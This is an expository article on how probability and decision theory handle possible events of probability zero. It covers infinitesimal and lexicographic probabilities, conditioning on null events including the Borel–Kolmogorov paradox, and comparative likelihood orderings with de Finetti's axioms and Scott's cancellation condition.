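# Comparative likelihood and infinitesimal probabilities in conditional probability and decision theory

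## When a possible event has probability zero

A null event is possible but has probability zero. If a dart lands at random on a line, it must hit some point, yet each point has probability zero. Ordinary probability theory treats null events almost as if they could not happen. Since the 1930s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have looked for models that treat them as infinitely unlikely but still possible. Some use infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Others order events by likelihood without giving them numbers, or keep several probability measures in a ranked list. The models address what to believe once a null event has occurred and how to choose between options that differ only if one occurs.

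### States, events and acts

The standard theory starts from a set of states. Each state is one complete way things might turn out, and exactly one is the true one. A roll of a six-sided die has six states. An event is a set of states, so "the die lands odd" is the set containing 1, 3 and 5. A probability measure P assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to the set of all states, and it is additive, meaning that when two events cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov gave the theory its standard axioms in 1933.

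The probability of A on the supposition that B occurs comes from the ratio formula:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the probability that a die shows 1, given that it lands odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Bayesian updating turns the formula into a rule for learning. When an agent becomes certain of some evidence E, their new probability for every event A should equal their old P(A given E). Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that this rule needs a value for every event conditional on every piece of evidence the agent might receive.

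Decision theorists describe an option, which they call an act, by its consequence in each state. A consequence's utility is a number for how good it is for the agent. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probability of each state. In the standard theory, the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

An agent can also rank acts on the supposition that a particular event S occurs. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) uses a definition of this conditional preference that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. To compare acts x and y given S, we replace the consequences of both outside S with those of some third act z. The agent prefers x to y given S if they prefer the altered x to the altered y. Under the standard axioms, the choice of z makes no difference.

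### A die that can land on an edge

Real dice occasionally come to rest tilted against something. Blume and colleagues imagine a die that can land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners, which makes 26 states. An agent about to bet on the die thinks each face is as likely as any other face, and she thinks the same of the edges and of the corners. But she thinks the die is infinitely less likely to land on an edge than on a face, and infinitely less likely to land on a corner than on an edge.

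Coletti and Scozzafava, crediting Bruno de Finetti, define A as infinitely less probable than B if the probability of A, given that A or B occurs, is zero. So if the die is infinitely less likely to land on an edge than on a face, and the agent learns only that it has landed on one or the other, she gives "edge" probability zero.

This judgement is much stronger than "very unlikely". If she valued money at face value and put the probability of an edge at one in a million, a ticket paying $2 million if the die lands on an edge would be worth $2 to her, and she would give up a sure dollar for it. With a large enough prize, she would make such a trade at any positive real probability. As Blume and colleagues note, when every state has positive probability, all odds ratios are finite, so the agent must weigh gains in any one state against gains in any other. An agent who thinks edges infinitely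 less likely than faces would not give up the dollar for an edge ticket, however large the prize. The only real probability consistent with her refusal is zero, so an ordinary probability measure for this die assigns 1/6 to each face and 0 to each of the twenty edges and corners.

In the die example, the agent judged that some outcomes should have probability zero, and a different agent could have given them small positive probabilities instead. When there are enough possible outcomes, some must have probability zero. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) proves this with a counting argument. Take any collection of events no two of which can occur together. At most two of them can have probability 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have probability 1/n or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so the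 events with positive probability can be arranged in a list, possibly an infinite one. The points on a line are uncountable, which means that no such list can include them all. An ordinary measure that gives a probability to every point must therefore give zero to uncountably many of them.

### Three failures

It seems obvious that each edge has probability 1/12 given that the die lands on an edge, but the ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The formula gives 0/0 even for the probability that the die lands on an edge given that it lands on an edge, which Hájek thinks must be 1 if anything about conditional probability is certain. The agent also cannot state her full view of the die. She can say that edges are infinitely less likely than faces, because "face or edge" has probability 1. But to say that corners are infinitely less likely than edges, she needs a probability given "edge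 or corner", which is again 0/0.

An agent may need probabilities conditional on an event that has probability zero. Before the die is rolled, she still regards an edge landing as possible, and she may be about to see one. Easwaran seems right, though, that this need doesn't arise in some of Hájek's cases. If a coin has already landed heads and the agent knows it, she has no use for the probability that it landed tails given that it landed tails, because nobody is going to learn that it landed tails or act on it.

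Suppose that she does. She then hears that the die has landed on an edge and needs new probabilities for which edge it is. Under the updating rule, these should be her old probabilities given an edge landing, but she has none. The rule doesn't even narrow her options, because when the ratio formula is written as a product, P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B), and P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A given B). She could become certain of one edge or spread her belief evenly over all twelve, and her earlier probabilities would not favor either.

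The remaining failure concerns choice, and it arises before anyone rolls the die. Offer the agent two bets:

- Bet x pays $1 if the die lands on the face marked 1, and nothing otherwise.
- Bet y pays $1 if the die lands on the face marked 1 or on any edge, and nothing otherwise.

Bet y is at least as good as x in all 26 states and better in 12 of them, so y weakly dominates x. The requirement never to choose a weakly dominated act is called admissibility. But if utility equals dollars, both bets have an expected utility of 1/6, so the standard theory makes the agent indifferent between them and permits her to take x. She is also indifferent, given an edge landing, between winning a dollar and winning nothing, and would be even if the choice were between winning a fortune and losing everything she owns.

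An event is Savage-null if an agent is indifferent between all acts on it. In the standard theory, as Blume and colleagues set it out, an event is Savage-null exactly when its probability is zero. This is a problem when a possible event has probability zero. With the die, the agent's choices take no account of twenty states that she considers possible.

A little algebra shows why learning and choice fail together. Take two acts x and y that agree outside an event S. The difference between their expected utilities is the sum, over the states s in S, of

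P(s) × [utility of x in s − utility of y in s].

When P(S) is positive, dividing this sum by P(S) replaces each P(s) with P(s given S) and doesn't change the ranking of the acts, so the agent's choices given S follow her updated probabilities. When P(S) is zero, every state in S also has probability zero, because part of an event can't be more probable than the whole. The sum is then zero for any pair of acts, which is why the agent is indifferent between them. Dividing by P(S) can't recover the updated probabilities, because it means dividing zero by zero, as it did in the ratio formula. The agent had views about how the edges compare with one another and with the corners, but a single real-valued measure gives them all probability zero, so her comparisons can't be recovered from it.

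### A rank or an infinitesimal in place of zero

The proposed remedy replaces zero with something that still distinguishes one null event from another. One option is a rank. The agent keeps a list of probability measures, the first covering the faces, the second the edges and the third the corners. She compares acts by the first measure and consults a later one only to break a tie. Bets x and y tie at 1/6 on the faces, so she compares them on the edges, where y is better. Another option is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity ε smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. If all the edges together have probability ε, and each edge has ε/12, then the probability of a particular edge given an edge landing is (ε/12)/ε = 1/12. Bet y is now worth ε more than bet x, so the agent prefers it, but no real-valued prize on the edges can make up for losing a dollar on the faces.

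| Where the die lands | Number of states | Ordinary probability of each | Probability of each in a ranked list | Probability of each with an infinitesimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 in the first measure | (1 − ε − ε²)/6 |
| Edge | 12 | 0 | 1/12 in the second measure | ε/12 |
| Corner | 8 | 0 | 1/8 in the third measure | ε²/8 |

The two repairs are closely related. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, explains that a list of two measures can be read, roughly, as the first plus ε times the second. A ranked list helps only with states to which at least one of its measures gives positive probability. Blume and colleagues first give their agent measures only for faces and edges, so a corner landing is still Savage-null for her. Adding the third measure, for corners, removes the last Savage-null event.

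Both repairs give up the Archimedean condition, which requires that no positive quantity be infinitely small relative to another. The real numbers satisfy it because any positive real number, added to itself enough times, exceeds 1, but no finite sum of copies of ε does. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, calls number systems that contain quantities like ε non-Archimedean. The standard axioms for preferences also include an Archimedean condition, which must be weakened before an agent can bet on the die in this way.

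### Who wanted the remedy, and why

In 1931, as Wenmackers recounts, de Finetti proposed rules for ordering events by likelihood without using numbers. One rule puts every possible event strictly above the impossible one. He saw that such an ordering can be finer than any assignment of real numbers, though one could still measure it with real numbers, he wrote, by "neglecting the infinitely small probabilities". In 1936 he considered keeping these probabilities, in a hierarchy of values each infinitely small compared with the one before. He decided instead to stay with real numbers and drop countable additivity, the rule that extends addition of probabilities to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. He also doubted that possible events of probability zero were more than theoretical constructions, since observing one would take infinitely many experiments or a perfectly exact measurement.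 That is a fair point about darts and points on a line, but it has less force for the die, since anyone can see it land on an edge.

Another group wanted to start from conditional probability, so that P(A given B) could have a value even when P(B) is zero. Halpern traces the formal idea to de Finetti's work of 1936 and a 1934 book by the philosopher Karl Popper, and a less formal version to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. In a 1938 note, Popper described probability as a function of two arguments, but his axioms there still started from unconditional probability. By 1959 he had published axioms that start from conditional probability. Langtry reports that Popper wanted to prove that universal statements, such as laws of nature, have probability zero. If they do, asking how likely an observation is given a law means conditioning on something with probability zero, which his later axioms allow.

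The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published axioms for conditional probability in 1955. Hájek thinks that conditions with probability zero were the main motive for Popper, Rényi and others who did similar work. According to *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces* (Taraldsen, 2019), Rényi also needed to allow unbounded measures, whose total is infinite, such as length along an endless line. Such a measure cannot be scaled to add up to 1, but it still gives sensible ratios within any stretch of finite length. *On Conditional Probability Spaces Generated by a Dimensionally Ordered Set of Measures* (Rényi, 1956) was a forerunner of the ranked list.

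The philosopher Abner Shimony approached the problem through betting, also in 1955. He held that a rational agent should never accept bets that might lose her money and could not win her any. This requires her to assign a positive probability to every possible event. Wenmackers quotes his remark that with infinitely many possibilities, the right betting rate would have to be an infinitesimal, which the real numbers do not contain. At the time, infinitesimals had a poor reputation among mathematicians, who had removed them from calculus in the nineteenth century. Abraham Robinson gave them a consistent foundation in the 1960s.

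Game theorists have the most practical reason to care about such events. In a game played in stages, a player's plan includes what to do even at points that the plan keeps the game from reaching. Those points have probability zero if everyone behaves as expected, but whether the plan makes sense can depend on what the player would believe and do there. Reinhard Selten worked on such problems in 1965 and 1975, David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982, and Roger Myerson in 1986. Halpern cites all of them as evidence that null events are critical to strategic reasoning, even though they may seem of little practical interest. He finds the same problem in philosophers' work on "if" sentences and in artificial intelligence research on conclusions that new information can overturn.

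Blume and colleagues also had games in mind. They could have secured admissibility and updating by forbidding null events, but they rejected this as too restrictive. In many equilibria, each player is certain which action the others will take, so the actions not taken must be null. A player may still be unwilling to exclude those actions from consideration entirely, and which actions are null depends on the equilibrium.

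## Deciding whether ordinary probabilities will do

Infinitesimals and ranked lists make a model harder to build and check, and a modeller can often do without them. The modeller can give every state a small positive real probability, condition on the result of a measurement instead of on an event by itself, or leave some conditional probabilities undefined and see whether the application needs them.

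### Small positive probabilities

For the die that can land on a face, an edge or a corner, we can give the edges and corners a small total probability δ, with each getting a positive share. The ratio formula then works for every event that can happen. No such event is Savage-null, and an agent who maximizes expected utility never picks a weakly dominated bet. As long as the stakes are modest, she also bets like someone who thinks edges infinitely unlikely.

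How small δ must be depends on the stakes. Suppose act x beats act y by an average of g when the die lands on a face, and y beats x by at most M on any edge or corner. Then the agent is sure to prefer x if

(1 − δ)g > δM, which is the same as δ < g/(g + M).

If x pays $1 on one face and y pays nothing on any face, g is 1/6. With prizes of up to $1,000 on the edges and corners, the payoffs on the faces determine which bet is better as long as δ is below 1/6001. An agent with δ = 1/10,000 meets this condition. But a ticket that pays $1 million on any edge or corner is worth $100 to her, so she would give up the $1 bet for it.

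An agent might treat faces as infinitely more likely than edges, and edges as infinitely more likely than corners. For any finite list of acts, a small enough δ reproduces all of this agent's choices, provided that corners get a probability of the order of δ². Ordinary probabilities therefore suffice when there are finitely many states and the modeller knows in advance which acts will be on offer. They fail when the stakes have no limit.

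It also fails when there are too many possibilities. By Hájek's counting argument, only countably many mutually exclusive events can have positive real probability, so a modeller who wants positive probabilities everywhere must divide a continuous line into countably many pieces. This restriction matters little for evidence. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, points out that an experiment has only finitely many distinguishable outcomes, and that even an observer with unlimited powers of discrimination could record only finitely many in a finite notebook. The restriction matters more for hypotheses, because Easwaran notes that scientists treat "this quantity exceeds p/q" as meaningful for every fraction p/q, and these claims together distinguish uncountably many possible values. He also rejects the idea that quantum mechanics makes space and time discrete. But the ratio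 formula is still enough for a scientist who considers a continuous range of hypotheses, provided she updates only on evidence that has positive probability.

### Conditioning on a measurement

Kolmogorov had a way to handle exact values of continuous quantities. A quantity X, such as a length or an angle, divides the states into a partition: a collection of events exactly one of which must occur. Here there is one event, or cell, for each value of X. Kolmogorov's method assigns a probability of A given X = x for all the values x together, and requires them to average out correctly:

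P(A and X lies in D) = ∫ P(A given X = x) dμ(x), with the integral taken over D,

for every range of values D, where μ is the probability distribution of X.

Myrvold adapts an example from Thomas Bayes. Someone throws a ball at random onto a square table with sides of length 1, and it lands at distance x from the left side. They then throw a second ball, which has probability x of landing to the left of the first, although the first ball had probability zero of landing at exactly distance x.

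The averaging condition doesn't determine the answer at every x. Changing the answer at a single x leaves all the integrals unchanged, so two solutions can disagree on a set of values with total probability zero. Requiring the answer to vary continuously with x usually leaves only one solution. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, describe the procedure as conditioning on the random variable first and then plugging in the observed value. On their account, nobody doing ordinary Bayesian statistics conditions directly on the event that X = x.

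The distinction matters because the same null event can be a value of two different quantities. The standard example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which goes back to Émile Borel in 1909. Suppose we pick a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth, so that equal areas have equal probabilities. If the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles, how likely is it to be within 45° of the equator, and so nearer the equator than a pole?

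Suppose first that we learn the point's longitude. A thin slice of surface between two neighboring meridians is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Its width at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, so the latitude has density ½ cos φ, and the answer is

½ ∫ cos φ dφ from −45° to 45° = sin 45° = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Now suppose we learn the point's distance from the great circle, and it is zero. A thin band around the circle has practically the same width all the way round, so equal lengths of it have equal areas, and the answer is 1/2.

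| Part of the great circle | Probability, using thin slices between meridians | Probability, using a thin band of even width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 30° of the equator | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Within 45° of the equator | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| Within 30° of a pole | 0.13 | 1/3 |

There is an argument for each answer. About 71% of the sphere's surface is nearer the equator than a pole, and every point lies on some meridian. If the probability of being nearer the equator were 1/2 on each meridian, the average over all meridians could not be 0.71. But rotating the sphere so that the great circle slides along itself changes nothing in the description of the problem, which favors an even spread along the circle.

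Myrvold points out that a great circle is the same set of points however we approach it, and only the conditional probabilities depend on the approach. So the physicist Edwin Jaynes seems wrong to have thought that "great circle" was itself ambiguous until someone specified the limiting process that produces it. Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is "inadmissible".

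According to Easwaran, this leaves us to choose between letting conditional probability depend on the event, the condition and the partition from which the condition comes, and insisting that it depends only on the event and the condition, which means giving up conglomerability in some cases. Conglomerability requires the probability of an event to lie within the range of its probabilities given the cells of a partition. An agent who violates it can know before an experiment that every possible result will raise her confidence in some hypothesis, and a bookmaker who knows how she updates can exploit this.

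Dependence on the partition also has a drawback, because two people with the same initial probabilities can learn the same fact and end up disagreeing. This is tolerable if one of them measured longitude and the other measured distance from the circle. But if nobody measured anything, there is no reason to prefer either partition.

We also can't invent a partition to suit the problem. The obvious one has two cells, "on the circle" and "off the circle", but Yan and colleagues observe that the averaging condition then fixes the probabilities given "off" and doesn't constrain those given "on". The die has the same problem. If we divide its states into faces, edges and corners, "edge" is a single cell with probability zero, and it has no neighboring cells from which we could get an answer by continuity. So Kolmogorov's method works for exact values on a continuous scale, but the agent can't use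 it to work out which edge to expect.

### Adding a distance, or fixing the observation

Two recent proposals try to make conditioning on null events more systematic. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, add a measure of distance between states. To condition on a null set A, they consider the distributions whose average squared distance from A is at most σ² and choose the one that departs least from the original, as measured by relative entropy. (They cap the distances for technical reasons, which doesn't affect the result.) The chosen distribution's density at each point is the original density times a factor proportional to exp(−ad²), where d is the point's distance from A and a grows as σ shrinks. If the resulting distributions approach a limit as σ goes to zero, that limit is the distribution given A.

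Once the modeller has chosen a distance, there is at most one answer, and it agrees with the ratio formula whenever A has positive probability. On the sphere, the probability of being within 30° of the equator is 1/3 using distance along the surface and 1/2 using distance on a flat map with latitude and longitude as its axes. These are the two answers in the table, and Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge that the modeller still has to choose the distance.

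They put that choice into the model, where data can sometimes inform it. In one simulation they estimated the orientation of a rigid body from a noisy sensor, while a second instrument accepted only trials in which the body's heading was within a small tolerance of a target. The analysis produced 90% intervals with the right coverage when it used the same distance as that instrument. Using a different distance made the coverage wrong, and the error grew with the sensor noise. On real measurements of magnetized rocks from 11 sites, distances that respected the geometry of directions predicted better than a flat map at seven sites, by a small margin on average.

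The simulation is good evidence that the distance matters, but the instrument had a tolerance. The event "within a small tolerance of the target" has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies to it. The null event was a convenient approximation to this thin event, and the distance described the thin event's shape. If a null event doesn't come from an instrument, the modeller has no tolerance to guide the choice of distance. Yan and colleagues object to geometric solutions in general because they think events should have meaning without a position in Euclidean space. This seems right for an opponent's surprising move in a game, which isn't at any obvious distance from the other moves.

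Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, approaches the problem through programs that draw random quantities and let users condition on observations. Many probabilistic programming languages multiply probability densities and probabilities as if they were interchangeable, which can give wrong answers even when the evidence isn't null. Suppose a fair coin decides how to generate a number Z. On heads, Z is uniform between 0 and 1. On tails, it is exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal probability. Observing Z = 1 has probability 1/4, all of it from tails, so tails has conditional probability 1. Treating densities and probabilities as interchangeable gives tails a probability of only 1/3.

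Another approach surrounds a null event E with events E₁, E₂, E₃, ..., each of positive probability, that shrink down to E. It defines the probability of A given E as the limit of P(A given Eₙ). Saad proves that no probability measure can match this limit for every event A. P(E given Eₙ) is always zero, so the limit gives E probability zero. Yet the limit gives each Eₖ probability 1, and since the Eₖ shrink to E, countable additivity would require E to have probability 1. This doesn't refute Trésor and Lukashchuk, who use a weaker kind of limit. They require only the averages of bounded continuous functions to converge, which allows the limiting distribution to give E probability 1.

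Saad's own solution is to build Kolmogorov's partition into the programming language. A program must declare a single observation function, which stays the same whatever its value, and the user then conditions on that value. Saad derives an explicit version of Bayes' rule for such programs, including ones with loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous quantities. The rule is guaranteed to hold for almost every observation, assuming the data come from the model.

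Some programs that people have wanted to write do not qualify. In one, a coin flip decides whether to take a noisy measurement of a person's height or of their weight. The user conditions on "the height reading was 2 meters or the weight reading was 90 kilograms". The density-based rule gives a different conclusion if height is measured in centimeters instead of meters, and the conclusion under the shrinking-events rule depends on how fast the user shrinks the interval around each reading. Saad shows that this event and the corresponding events for other readings cannot all be described as a single quantity taking different values. The paper leaves probabilities given a null event alone undetermined, as Kolmogorov did.

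### Leaving the probability undefined

Myrvold thinks we should usually accept the gap, partly because our intuitions about null events are less reliable than they seem. Hájek imagines a dart that lands at random between 0 and 1, and asks for the probability that it hit 1/4, given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4. He answers, "1/2, surely". Myrvold describes the same dart and the same two points using the square root of the dart's position, y. The points become 1/2 and √3/2, and y has density 2y. The density at √3/2 is √3 times the density at 1/2, which suggests a probability of about 0.37 for the lower point, rather than 1/2.

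We can avoid the contradiction by treating the members of any finite set of points as equally likely, whatever the density. Then if a distribution has a sharp peak at 1/2, we must say that 1/2 and 9/10 are equally likely, given that the outcome was one of them.

Symmetries can also conflict. Cian Dorr's Eternal Coin is a fair coin that someone tosses every day, through an infinite past and an infinite future. Heads on every past day is a null event, and so is heads on every future day. Dorr assumes that each has positive probability given that at least one of them occurs, and that it makes no difference which day we call today. It follows that the coin is certain to land heads today, given heads on every past day. But the tosses are independent, so that probability should be 1/2. Dorr gives up independence. Myrvold would keep both independence and the principle that it makes no difference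 which day we call today, and leave the conditional probabilities undefined.

Myrvold also argues that we lose very little. A statistician can update her probabilities for ranges of a parameter on data of positive probability, without conditioning on an exact parameter value. If two versions of a physical theory disagree only about what happens after a set of histories whose total probability is zero, they give every set of complete histories the same probability, so Myrvold counts them as one theory. David Lewis's Principal Principle tells us to believe A to degree x, given that the objective chance of A is x, but the probability that the chance is exactly x may be zero. Myrvold says we can instead require that our confidence in A lie within an interval, given that the chance lies in that interval, and apply this only to intervals with positive probability.

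Hájek's case against the ratio formula extends beyond conditions with probability zero to conditions with no probability at all. He thinks people had a concept of conditional probability before anyone wrote down the formula, so the formula can be wrong about it. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, even if we know nothing about Joe and have no probability for his tossing it. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result given that a physicist makes a certain measurement, but no probability that she will decide to make it. An agent choosing what to do needs the probability of each consequence given each act, and several philosophers deny that she can have probabilities for her own acts while she deliberates. Some sets of points on a line cannot have a probability under any countably additive uniform measure, but Hájek still thinks that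 a dart's landing in such a set has probability 1, given that it lands there.

He concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion, and that an unconditional probability is a probability conditional on something necessarily true. On his view, the ratio formula is still a correct constraint whenever both its terms have precise values and the denominator isn't zero.

Easwaran replies to several of these examples. If we are vague about whether Joe will toss the coin, we can represent our opinion by many precise probability functions, each of which gives a ratio of 1/2. Hájek thinks this replaces the ratio analysis rather than defending it. An agent's possible acts may be background assumptions for her probabilities, instead of events to which she assigns probabilities.

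Whoever is right about this, most of Hájek's examples don't support infinitesimals. Joe's toss has no probability, rather than probability zero, so giving it an infinitesimal probability would be a mistake. These examples support taking conditional probability as primitive, as Popper and Rényi did. Myrvold's reassurances also have a gap, because they apply only when the evidence an agent will receive has positive probability. The agent who gives edges probability zero can still see the die land on an edge. Myrvold could reply that she should have given edges a positive probability, but then a large enough prize on the edges would change her bets, which she was unwilling to accept.

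### A test for the modeller

Ordinary probabilities will do unless the task requires beliefs or choices given a specific null event and no privileged partition settles the answer. These choices include ones made in advance, such as a choice between two bets that differ only if the die lands on an edge.

A dart's position to the nearest millimeter has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies. If a navigator learns a ship's exact longitude from an instrument that measures longitude, the instrument's possible readings form the partition used for conditioning. For bets on the die, a small enough δ is sufficient if the stakes have a known limit.

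A single real-valued measure is not enough for bets on the die with no limit on the stakes, since no positive δ is small enough for every stake and no partition determines how to divide belief among the edges. Nor is it enough for a player in a finite game who must respond to a move she was certain her opponent would not make. Giving the move a small positive probability would remove the certainty that the modeller set out to represent, and the move is an isolated cell in any partition of what she might observe.

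A question about a great circle that involves no measurement also meets the test. But giving the circle an infinitesimal probability would not answer the question, because the modeller would still have to decide how to spread that probability along the circle.

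## Recording which events are more likely than which

An agent may have no number for the probability that a die lands on an edge and still be sure that an edge is less likely than a face and more likely than a corner. We can start a model from such comparisons and add numbers later, if any fit. Bernard Koopman, who studied these comparisons in 1940, thought they expressed "the primordial intuition of probability". Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, mention a more practical reason to start with them, which is that people's comparisons seem to be more reliable and more stable over time than their numerical estimates.

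We write A ≽ B for "A is at least as likely as B". If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, then A is more likely than B, which we write as A ≻ B or B ≺ A. If both hold, A and B are equally likely. The symbol ∅ stands for the impossible event.

### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti's rules for this relation, in the form that later authors mostly use, are these:

- Order: for any two events, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This forbids gaps, where the agent has no opinion about a pair of events, and cycles, where she thinks A more likely than B, B more likely than C and C more likely than A.
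- Non-negativity: A ≽ ∅ for every event A. Nothing can be less likely than the impossible event.
- Non-triviality: the event that contains every state is more likely than ∅. This forbids an agent who thinks all events equally likely, including the impossible one.
- Additivity: if C has no states in common with A or with B, then A ≽ B exactly when "A or C" ≽ "B or C". The agent can't change her mind about two events because we add the same states to both.

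Additivity excludes some rankings that look reasonable. One way to rank events from a ranking of states is to count A as at least as likely as B whenever each state in B has a state in A that is at least as likely. This rule correctly makes one face of the die more likely than all the edges together. But it also makes face 1 as likely as "face 1 or face 2", which violates additivity because face 2 is more likely than ∅. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, show that a small change makes such rankings consistent with probability: each state in B must be matched with a different state in A that is at least as likely. One face then no longer outranks two edges, because it can be matched with only one of them. A ranking of the states alone therefore isn't enough to establish that edges are infinitely less likely than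 faces.

In 1931, de Finetti proposed the rule that every possible event ranks above ∅. This rule, known as regularity, is stricter than non-negativity. In *Standard and Nonstandard Representability of Positive Uncertainty Orderings*, Capotorti, Coletti and Vantaggi (2014) explain that authors who want real-valued probabilities often have to settle for non-negativity when there are uncountably many states.

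### Five states that no numbers fit

Every ordinary probability measure produces a ranking that obeys the four axioms. According to *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024), de Finetti conjectured in 1951 that the converse also held. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted him in 1959 with a ranking of the events built from five states. It includes these comparisons:

- {4} ≺ {1, 3}
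- {2, 3} ≺ {1, 4}
- {1, 5} ≺ {3, 4}
- {1, 3, 4} ≺ {2, 5}

Suppose some probabilities p₁ to p₅ fit all four comparisons. Then the probabilities on the left must add up to less than those on the right. But states 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice on each side, and states 2 and 5 each occur once. Both sides therefore add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, so no such probabilities exist.

We can build a complete ranking of this kind by first giving states 1 to 5 probabilities of 5/44, 10/44, 6/44, 11/44 and 12/44. The two events in each comparison are then tied, at 11/44, 16/44, 17/44 and 22/44 respectively. The only other ties among the 32 events come from adding the same states to both sides of one of these four. The agent breaks each of the four ties in the direction shown above, and breaks the other ties to match. Her ranking of all 32 events satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms, including regularity.

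Infinitesimals don't help break the ties here. If we adjust the five probabilities by infinitesimal amounts d₁ to d₅, the first comparison requires d₄ < d₁ + d₃, and the other three impose similar conditions. Adding the four conditions again gives the same sum on both sides. The argument requires only that we can add and order the numbers, which is as true of infinitesimals as of real numbers.

*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that with fewer than five states, every ranking that obeys the axioms has a probability measure that fits it exactly. With five, some rankings have no exact fit, but there is always a measure that at worst turns some strict comparisons into ties, as ours did. With six, some rankings don't have even an approximate fit of this kind.

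### Scott's cancellation condition

The logician Dana Scott gave the missing requirement its standard form in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964). Take two lists of events of the same length, A₁, ..., Aₙ and B₁, ..., Bₙ. The lists are balanced if every state belongs to exactly as many of the A's as of the B's. Scott's condition is:

If the lists are balanced, and Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ.

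In other words, the agent can't favor the first list in some places without favoring the second somewhere else. In the five-state example, let the A's be the events on the right and the B's the events on the left. The first three comparisons favor the A's, so the condition requires {1, 3, 4} ≽ {2, 5}, but the agent thinks the opposite. Additivity is a special case, because the list ("A or C", B) balances the list ("B or C", A) whenever C shares no states with A or B.

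On a finite state space, a ranking satisfies this condition and the first three axioms if and only if there is a probability measure that gives A at least as high a probability as B exactly when A ≽ B. Ibeling and colleagues sketch a proof that treats the probability of each state as an unknown. Each comparison of events is then a linear inequality, and there are finitely many. By a standard theorem, either the inequalities have a solution or we can multiply some of them by whole numbers and add them up to get a contradiction, as we did with the five states. If there is a contradiction, we can write out each comparison as many times as its multiplier to get two balanced lists that break Scott's condition.

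Scott's condition is an infinite family of axioms, one for each length of list. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite set of axioms in a language that contains only comparisons can replace it, unless we add a stronger rule of inference. Their proof uses Peter Fishburn's result that, for every number of states m ≥ 6, there is a ranking without ties whose violations all involve at least m − 1 different comparisons. A modeller who looks only for short violations can therefore miss a longer one. But for any particular finite state space the check is finite, and she can test the inequalities with a linear programming routine.

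The stronger rule of inference suggests why an agent who already obeys de Finetti's axioms should also obey this condition. Suppose she tosses two fair coins unrelated to the five states. Each state now splits into four equally likely copies, one for each result of the tosses. Take the first comparison on the copies with two heads, the second on those with heads then tails, and so on. Since the four comparisons no longer overlap, additivity lets us combine them, and the combined event on the left is less likely than the one on the right. But each combined event contains two copies of states 1, 3 and 4 and one copy of states 2 and 5, so they must be equally likely. The agent's ranking obeyed de Finetti's axioms only because it left out the coins. It would be strange if two irrelevant coin tosses could make a reasonable set of opinions unreasonable, so this seems a good argument for Scott's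 condition.

### When the agent cannot compare two events

The 26 states of the die form more than 67 million events, and no agent has compared them all. An agent may also have considered two events and have no opinion about which is more likely. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues represent such an agent by a set of probability measures instead of one, and count A as at least as likely as B only if every measure in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. If some measures give A the higher probability and others give B the higher probability, the agent doesn't rank the two events.

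Scott's condition is too weak if an agent doesn't have to compare every pair of events. Suppose she judges that {1, 3} ≽ {2, 4} and {1, 4} ≽ {2, 3}. Any measure that fits both judgments satisfies p₁ + p₃ ≥ p₂ + p₄ and p₁ + p₄ ≥ p₂ + p₃. Adding these gives 2p₁ ≥ 2p₂, so she should judge that {1} ≽ {2}. If she had to compare every pair, Scott's condition would require this judgment, because the only alternative, {2} ≻ {1}, violates the condition when listed twice. If she may leave pairs unranked, she can avoid the violation by leaving {1} and {2} unranked. The repaired condition, which Harrison-Trainor and colleagues take from earlier work, allows the last pair of events to appear any number of times in the balanced lists, and so requires {1} ≽ {2} here.

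Capotorti and colleagues use a test that works for any list of comparisons, even if the list omits some combinations of its events. The agent bets on finitely many comparisons from the list. In each, she bets on the event she thinks at least as likely and against the other, with any positive stake. If no state gives her an overall gain, she must regard the two events in each pair as equally likely. The five-state ranking fails with four equal stakes, because her gains and losses cancel in every state although she thinks one event in each pair is strictly more likely than the other.

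A modeller who wants regularity has to check more than the events on the list. In an example from Capotorti and colleagues, three events A, B and C can't all occur together, and the agent judges that ∅ ≺ A ≺ B ≺ C, so each is more likely than the impossible event ∅. But she also judges "A or B" exactly as likely as "A, B or C", so C occurring without A or B, although possible, can be no more likely than ∅. Capotorti and colleagues therefore also require each of the smallest events we can form from the listed ones to be more likely than ∅. They add these requirements to the list before applying the test.

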